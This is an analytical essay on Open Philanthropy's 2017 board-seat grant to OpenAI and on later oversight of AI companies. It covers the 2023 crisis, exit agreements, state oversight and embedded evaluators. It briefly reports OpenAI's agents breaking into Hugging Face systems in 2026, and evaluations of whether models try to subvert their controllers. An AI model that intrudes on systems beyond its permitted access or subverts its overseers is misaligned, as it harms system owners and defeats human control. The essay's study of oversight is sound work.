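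Sarah Constantin objected that the foundation's largest grant, to an organisation that employed two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, looked like nepotism from outside. She noted that the foundation had published no comparison of the groups working on AI safety. She wrote that a funder who picks the organisation it can best influence will struggle to account for its spending, because its good effects happen "behind closed doors". She also feared that OpenAI's prominence would persuade technical people that making AI safe was a routine extension of machine learning, when she believed it would require whole new fields of mathematics or computer science.

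### Checking the foundation's judgement

Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* placed the grant in a longer history. GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy grew, began by identifying existing charities with good evidence behind them. Open Philanthropy then started developing its own programmes with the groups it funded. With the grant, it was buying influence over an organisation without any specific plan for using that influence. Hoffman argued that each stage relied on trust from the one before, and that nobody had checked whether the earlier predictions had come true.

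Hoffman's main example was VillageReach, a charity that worked on vaccine logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, but later came to doubt the evidence. According to Hoffman, GiveWell still counted donations to VillageReach in its measure of its own impact. He did not claim that the OpenAI grant was certainly wrong. He conceded that it might slightly improve how OpenAI was run, and that insiders might know things that were difficult to explain to outsiders.

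Hoffman also posted *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* on LessWrong, where some commenters thought he had made too much of the board seat. One pointed out that people can want a seat without believing they know better than the managers, since they may have a different view that the board should hear. Another raised an objection that has held up well, comparing Open Philanthropy to a hedge fund. A hedge fund can keep its methods secret because investors can see its returns, but nobody can measure how much a grant has reduced the risk from AI. When a foundation also keeps most of its reasoning private, outsiders can check neither the method nor the result.

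At an event in New York in May 2017, Karnofsky openly described forming a network of trusted people and acting on ideas that made sense to them, even when no quick write-up could persuade anyone else (transcript in Open Philanthropy 2017). He called this in some ways the opposite of GiveWell's approach. Relying on such a network can turn up opportunities that more cautious donors miss, but a mistake that everyone in the network shares is likely to go unnoticed.

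### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would help to bring about a race (Hoffman) | Largely true, but with many more competitors than two |
| OpenAI's openness would help less careful groups (Hoffman) | Partly true of its early research; it later kept its strongest models closed |
| OpenAI's research probably had little to do with superintelligence (Hoffman) | Looks wrong |
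| Groups working on long-term safety would find it harder to raise money (Hoffman) | No clear sign of this; Open Philanthropy reportedly gave about $300 million to work on existential risk from AI |
| People would read the grant as an endorsement (Hoffman) | True, according to both critics and defenders |
| The foundation would be unable to show what its influence had achieved (Constantin) | True so far |
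| Hardware and researchers would matter more than access to the results of 2017 (Christiano) | True |

Hoffman was right about the race, but that counts more against OpenAI than against the grant, because OpenAI already existed and the grant contributed to the race only to the extent that it helped OpenAI. His prediction about endorsement is more impressive, and it concerns the grant directly. The newcomer who remembered trusting in senior people's "secret subtle reasons" was the sort of person he had in mind.

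He wrongly took the promised $1 billion at face value. A more careful participant on LessWrong cited Gwern's estimate that OpenAI cost about $9 million a year to run, which was quite close to the figure on the 2016 tax return, though Gwern had no access to the accounts. The foundation wrote that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, but that share turned out to be large.

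Constantin's fear about machine learning is harder to judge. The systems that now worry people are neural networks, which supports Christiano's decision to work on them. It is still unclear whether his kind of method will be enough for much more capable systems.

**Nobody in these discussions asked whether the board could enforce its decisions.** Hoffman wrote of "buying control", but Karnofsky had only one of five votes on the board, or one of six by Loeber's list, which includes Sutskever. None of the critics considered that the staff and a large investor might together overturn a board decision. OpenAI had no investors then, but one commenter mentioned that a prominent researcher had recently gone back to Google Brain, and researchers who could leave that easily could also use the threat of leaving to put pressure on the board.

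The critics also did not consider that OpenAI might produce its own competitors. People who had helped build OpenAI founded both Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Constantin had worried that Karnofsky's friendships would make the foundation too generous to OpenAI, but Karnofsky eventually gave up his board seat because of his wife's role at a rival.

The turn to investors was easier to foresee, at least for people inside OpenAI, because its founders concluded that donations would not be enough at about the time Open Philanthropy was settling the grant. They may have told the foundation, in which case it knew that the nonprofit might soon need commercial money. Otherwise, it could have asked how OpenAI planned to pay for its research after the three-year grant ended.

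### Outcome bias

People tend to rate a decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if the decision-maker had the same information. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were identical. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The experimenters asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

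A second experiment, with 41 students, produced the same effect. The third used money, so that nobody could suspect the decision-maker of knowing more than the participants. Forty people judged a man who could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won.

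The fourth experiment found that outcomes also affected how competent people expected a physician to be in future, though only by about three points out of 100. In the fifth, 111 students rated how willing they were to let another student choose between two decks of cards for them both. One deck was half red and half black, the mix in the other was unknown, and a red card won $20. Some students read that their partner had drawn from the unknown deck and then switched to the known one. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. The losing partner had made the better choice, because drawing a black card first was a reason to leave the unknown deck, while drawing a red one was a reason to stay.

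These samples were small and mostly made up of students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original. Most people do not seem to regard judging by results as a mistake. Only 44 participants thought outcomes should not count, and even they rated the successes higher.

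The grant could easily be judged by its outcome in the same way. The failed dismissal makes it look foolish, but if the staff had accepted a new chief executive, many people would have praised Open Philanthropy for having the foresight to get a board seat. In either case, Open Philanthropy would have made the same decision in 2017 on the same evidence.

Outcomes are still some evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey gave their participants all the relevant odds, but they point out that when a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision. Outsiders judging Open Philanthropy are in that position. But when a grant is a long shot, its failure is only weak evidence that it was a bad one. Suppose that 90% of good grants of this kind fail, and 99% of bad ones do. One failure would then multiply the odds that the grant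 was bad by only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90). Proof that the grant had done serious *harm* would be much stronger evidence, because a careful funder should cause serious harm much less often than a careless one.

### Dissent and the bets never made

In the forum debate over Fowler's post, one participant proposed judging leaders by how they had treated dissent at the time. Open Philanthropy does fairly well by that standard. It published its reasons and took questions on its blog. When someone there asked who should hold the seat, the person who replied, evidently Karnofsky, said the foundation had considered people from outside, but he declined to explain its choice. He added that he was consulting other AI safety people "pretty heavily" about his goals for the partnership. Christiano argued with Hoffman in public and conceded some of his points. Nothing in these exchanges suggests anyone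 tried to silence critics.

However, the test misses people who kept quiet. Hoffman had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI risk, and had found none who would defend its original plan as their own opinion. It troubled him that so few of them complained in public. They had a reason to be tactful, since Open Philanthropy funded much of the field. Karnofsky knew that philanthropists find it hard to get honest feedback, and discussed this in his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. People can also be polite to critics and still ignore them. A stricter test would be whether any objections had changed the plan, and neither the grant page nor the blog reply mentions one that did.

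Another participant wanted to count the bets a foundation never makes as well as the ones that fail. Hoffman had suggested several other bets in 2017. The foundation could have given similar sums, without conditions, to the safety groups it already trusted. It could have tried to put someone else on OpenAI's board, such as the AI researcher Stuart Russell or the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Or Karnofsky could have started his own safety research organisation. Turning OpenAI down would also have been a bet, and critics in 2023 might well have asked why the foundation had passed up a seat on the board of the most important AI company in the world.

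This is a good correction to a debate about one visible grant, but if critics judge the missed bets by their results, they will only spread outcome bias over more decisions. In the gambling experiment, people rated the safe choice lower when they learned that the gamble would have won. To avoid this bias, a foundation would have to write down its estimates before it knew the results, for the proposals it rejected as well as those it funded, and check them later. Hoffman was asking for much the same thing when he complained that nobody audited the predictions. Critics can never tell from one grant whether "a relatively small chance" was an honest estimate, though they might be able to tell from the records of a hundred.

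### A fair ex ante judgement

On the public evidence, the grant was defensible, but the argument for it was badly incomplete. A well-informed person in March 2017 could reasonably have believed that OpenAI would matter enormously, that its leaders cared about safety, and that a seat on its board was worth having. They could also have seen that OpenAI might intensify a race, that a grant might serve as an endorsement, and that two of the advisors who rated OpenAI so highly were its employees. Open Philanthropy published no answer to the first two problems and only disclosed the third. It can also fairly be faulted for having no visible plan to keep its influence after three years.

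None of these points requires hindsight, since critics raised most of them within weeks. But they are far from enough to show that the grant was so obviously bad that nobody involved should be trusted again. Defenders can't show that it was a good bet on average either, because nobody outside the foundation knows how likely it thought success and harm were.

Several unpublished records would help, if they still exist:

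- the internal case for the grant, including any estimate of the harm it might do;
- notes of the foundation's talks with safety organisations and other AI laboratories, which would show whether anyone warned against it;
- whatever OpenAI told the foundation in early 2017 about how it would pay for computing;
- the agreement about the board seat, including how long it lasted and whether the foundation asked for more;
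- the yearly reviews, the review due in 2020 and the minutes of the board meetings that Karnofsky attended.

The reviews and minutes could show how soon the foundation noticed that OpenAI was changing, and how it responded while Karnofsky still had a vote, but they come too late to show whether the original decision was sound.

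## How the crisis changed the argument about working with AI companies

Matsakis and Albergotti's Semafor article, which blamed effective altruism's insularity for the crisis, also quoted Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the movement's most prominent backers. Tallinn had put millions into AI start-ups and nonprofits with links to effective altruism. He said the crisis "highlights the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should therefore not rely on them to work as intended. Matsakis and Albergotti took this to mean that he now questioned the merits of running companies on the movement's philosophy.

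A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Tallinn had said only that these schemes were not enough, which was not a criticism of effective altruism. The reader doubted that many people working on AI safety had ever claimed the schemes were enough.

OpenAI's board had all the legal power it needed to dismiss the chief executive, yet he was back within five days. One such failure is enough to show that nobody should rely on a safeguard. It would take much more evidence to show that people who worry about AI should never fund, advise or work for the companies that build it.

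Others drew broader conclusions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called the nonprofit "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". But the dismissal tested only one kind of engagement, a vote on a board, in its most drastic use, and not grants for safety research, jobs on safety teams or outside inspection. It was a poor test of board seats too, because the directors gave no reasons, and nobody can tell how much of the failure came from the structure and how much from the way they used it.

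One lesson that still applies is that an overseer who depends on a company's goodwill may lose power just when using it would hurt the company. Any later arrangement therefore has to specify who can remove the overseer, who can publish the findings, and what happens if staff or investors resist. Under the 2017 arrangement, a majority of OpenAI's directors could remove Karnofsky, he had no known right to tell the public what he saw, and nobody seems to have planned for such resistance.

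### Withdrawing help from OpenAI

Some people concluded that the safety community should stop helping OpenAI altogether. On this view, a company listens to safety advocates while it needs their money and skills. Once it is rich, it can ignore them, but their presence still makes it look responsible.

The history of OpenAI's safety teams fits this view. The Next Web reported that the company dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power less than a year earlier. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and some of the work presumably continued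 elsewhere, so the closures are only rough evidence of how much OpenAI cared about safety.

The exit agreements did more to damage trust. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreements were tied to employees' shares, so anyone who spoke out could lose a great deal of money, as The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* explained. Altman said he had not known about this threat and was embarrassed by it. After protests, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, one of them, credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear "other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal or a lawsuit.

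One argument for taking a job at an AI company is that insiders can warn everyone else if something goes wrong. The agreements weakened this argument because insiders with something to report risked punishment for reporting it. Outsiders also could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed an agreement.

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should take OpenAI off its job board. He thought the exit agreements, among other things, had shown that the company was untrustworthy, and that effective altruists should stop sending it talented people. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But he said that listing a job did not endorse the employer, and that the job board was there to point people to work on important problems.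 After that spring's news, 80,000 Hours had cut its OpenAI listings to roles in safety and information security.

Barnes could argue that a security engineer mostly makes it harder for someone to steal a dangerous model, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant was general support that paid for whatever OpenAI wanted to do. But a reader who finds OpenAI on a job board for high-impact work may well take the listing as a recommendation, despite any disclaimer. Hoffman had made the same complaint about the grant in 2017.

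Supporters of complete withdrawal also tend to overlook that outsiders learned about the exit agreements from people who had worked at OpenAI. If everyone who worried about AI had stayed away, the company might have behaved no better, and fewer people would have known. Arnold and Barnes based their cases mainly on what became public in 2024, and neither needed the board crisis to make his argument.

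### Relying on law

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees could escape their directors' authority by moving to Microsoft. A law would have applied to them at both companies, which is the best reason to prefer legislation to a clever corporate structure. Toner and McCauley drew this lesson from their own defeat, writing that AI companies could not govern themselves.

A group of current and former employees came close to the same view in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), most of the signatories came from OpenAI, two came from Google DeepMind, and about half were anonymous. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and doubted that special corporate structures could change this. Yet they mostly asked companies for voluntary promises to support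 open criticism and not to punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill to put safety requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed it. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign an exit agreement, was disappointed by the company's opposition but not surprised. Critics attacked the bill for its support from groups with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose poor reputation the board crisis had made worse. They said that a fixation on extinction would produce laws that stifle innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. A year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and protects employees who report serious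 risks.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blamed the safety community's own habits for part of this weakness. The field was built on the idea that a small group of very clever people could quietly save the world without asking permission. A seat on a private company's board suited that approach much better than a campaign for legislation would have. Meanwhile, industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled the space the field left in public debate.

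### The attorneys general and Christiano's appointment

State governments did gain some power over OpenAI, through charity law. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have reduced its nonprofit to a minority shareholder that mostly made grants. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities in their states. After about a year of scrutiny they accepted a different plan, with some 20 requirements. The main ones were these:

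- On questions of safety and security, the nonprofit's mission legally takes precedence over profit.
- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or stop its release.
- The attorneys general hold regular meetings with the board and senior staff, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight.

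Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had campaigned against the December plan, thought the result was far better than that plan but worse than OpenAI's founding promise. In particular, the nonprofit lost its exclusive claim to any AGI the company builds, and Microsoft can sell such a system until 2032.

Karnofsky and Toner had no outside enforcer to back them. Now two state governments can sue if OpenAI breaks its new commitments, and employees cannot remove the states by threatening to resign. But the committee that is supposed to act first looks weaker. In late 2025 it had four part-time members and no permanent staff, and Whitmer doubted that they would be willing to block a product worth billions. One of the four was D'Angelo, who had kept his board seat after the 2023 crisis.

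Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. No funder obtained the seat for him. He also has more options than Karnofsky or Toner had, because the committee can hold back a single model without dismissing the chief executive. Karnofsky and Toner could do little except try to persuade OpenAI's leaders or vote to dismiss them.

His power is also limited. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is only an observer on the company's board and has no vote there. His fellow directors can presumably remove him, and the announcement does not mention any right to publish a dissent. He is keeping his post as an adviser at the US government centre that tests advanced models, but he will take no part there in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations, so the government is losing some of his expertise to OpenAI.

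The board crisis did not directly cause either change. The attorneys general were responding to the restructuring plan, and the foundation presented Christiano's appointment as building on the commitments made to them.

### Whether Anthropic repeats the 2017 bet

Another response was to back a company with better intentions. Anthropic was the obvious choice, and Tallinn had made this bet before the crisis. He and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and about a year later Bankman-Fried bought $500 million of non-voting shares. Karnofsky went to work there in 2025.

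The man who warned against relying on voluntary governance owned part of Anthropic, which had its own version of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets trustees who own no shares choose a majority of the directors. But as Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's investors had no such formal power in November 2023, so in this respect Anthropic's trustees had weaker protection than OpenAI's directors.

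In a later forum exchange, a critic told Tallinn that it would have been better to coordinate against creating another AGI company. Tallinn replied that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. He thought they had not wanted venture capitalists' pursuit of profit to play a big part early on. He granted that having investors like him might have helped with recruitment. Wei Dai had turned down the chance to invest, largely because it would signal approval, a concern that had also made Tallinn hesitate. But when Tallinn tried to imagine a world in which he had declined, it did not seem obviously better.

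Moskovitz defends the 2017 grant in much the same way, and Hoffman's old objection about endorsement applies to both.

The critic suggested that investors with doubts about a company should publish them before investing, so that people considering working there know what to watch for. This would take little effort and would have improved the 2017 grant page.

Unlike a donation, an investment can earn money to spend on other things. Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Grants through the fund he supports rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. But this makes safety work depend on the success of the companies it is supposed to restrain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform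 for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that investigated, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Berger, the foundation's chief executive, expected new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

Anthropic's supporters can now cite its refusal in February 2026 to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that the government declared the company a threat to the supply chain and barred it from federal contracts. This is better evidence of a company's values than anything Open Philanthropy had published about OpenAI in 2017, because Anthropic was penalized for keeping to its policy. It also shows how little one careful company can prevent,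 since OpenAI quickly offered to do what Anthropic had refused to do.

People can back an AI company and still want stricter laws. Vox reported that Anthropic had set up a political fund for candidates who favour AI regulation, in opposition to a fund that OpenAI backed. (Vox disclosed that an early investor in Anthropic is the main donor to a foundation that helps fund some of Vox's journalism.) But people who think the 2017 grant helped to start a race can say the same of the early investments in Anthropic, which is now one of the leading competitors.

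### Outside evaluators

People who still wanted to engage with AI companies looked for rights that the companies could not easily ignore. The Hugging Face attack prompted the most ambitious attempt, in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators would have to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

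Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

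Before Anthropic announced these terms, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already concluded that it was not. Gyges argued that METR had too few people and was too close to the industry, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit. The personal ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 raised the same problem.

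METR's right to publish still has value. In November METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to significantly speed up the development of its models, which alarmed people who fear that AI systems will soon build their own successors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that the report had led to calls for new regulation. Karnofsky never published anything comparable about OpenAI during his four years on its board.

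OpenAI's programme is more limited. The company named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to check whether models try to subvert the people who control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

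Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

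Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start one, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. He quoted Apollo's terms on publication, which let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

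| Arrangement | Who can remove the overseer | What the overseer can publish | If staff or investors resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's seat, 2017 | A majority of OpenAI's directors | No known right to publish | No known plan |
| Attorneys general, 2025 | Voters in California and Delaware | Legal agreements and court filings | They can sue OpenAI |
| Safety committee, with Christiano since 2026 | Presumably the foundation's board | No known right to publish dissent | It can stop a release, but staff can still leave |
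| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, by ending the arrangement | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions | It can only publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI, 2026 | The pilot ends after four months | Two reports, including what it could not assess | It can only publish |

No arrangement does well on all three questions. The evaluators can tell the public far more than Karnofsky could, but they cannot stop anything, and the companies can end their access. The attorneys general are the hardest to remove, but they depend on others to notice a problem inside the company.

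### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

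OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not give details.

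Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak has said that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the rules for the investigation were still changing and he had tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but they did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to humans. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking to the press.

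Outsiders cannot settle this. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the three naturally describe their conduct in the best light. But OpenAI has asked the public to accept a serious accusation without examples, much as its old board did when it dismissed Altman. In an earlier case, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher and ally of Sutskever, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*.

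The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. METR kept its place in the November programme, but with narrower access than Altman had promised. Nobody has shown that the dismissals caused this. The dismissals could still limit what evaluators learn, because an employee who saw Korbak lose his job may hesitate to speak even to an approved assessor.

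Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, among others, and ended it with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the line employees had posted in November 2023 to support Altman. In 2026, by contrast, 394 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter calling for a slowdown. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman gave way to employees in a separate dispute. But the 394 signatories were a far smaller share of OpenAI's much larger staff than the 97 per cent who had threatened to leave in 2023, and the three researchers did not get their jobs back.
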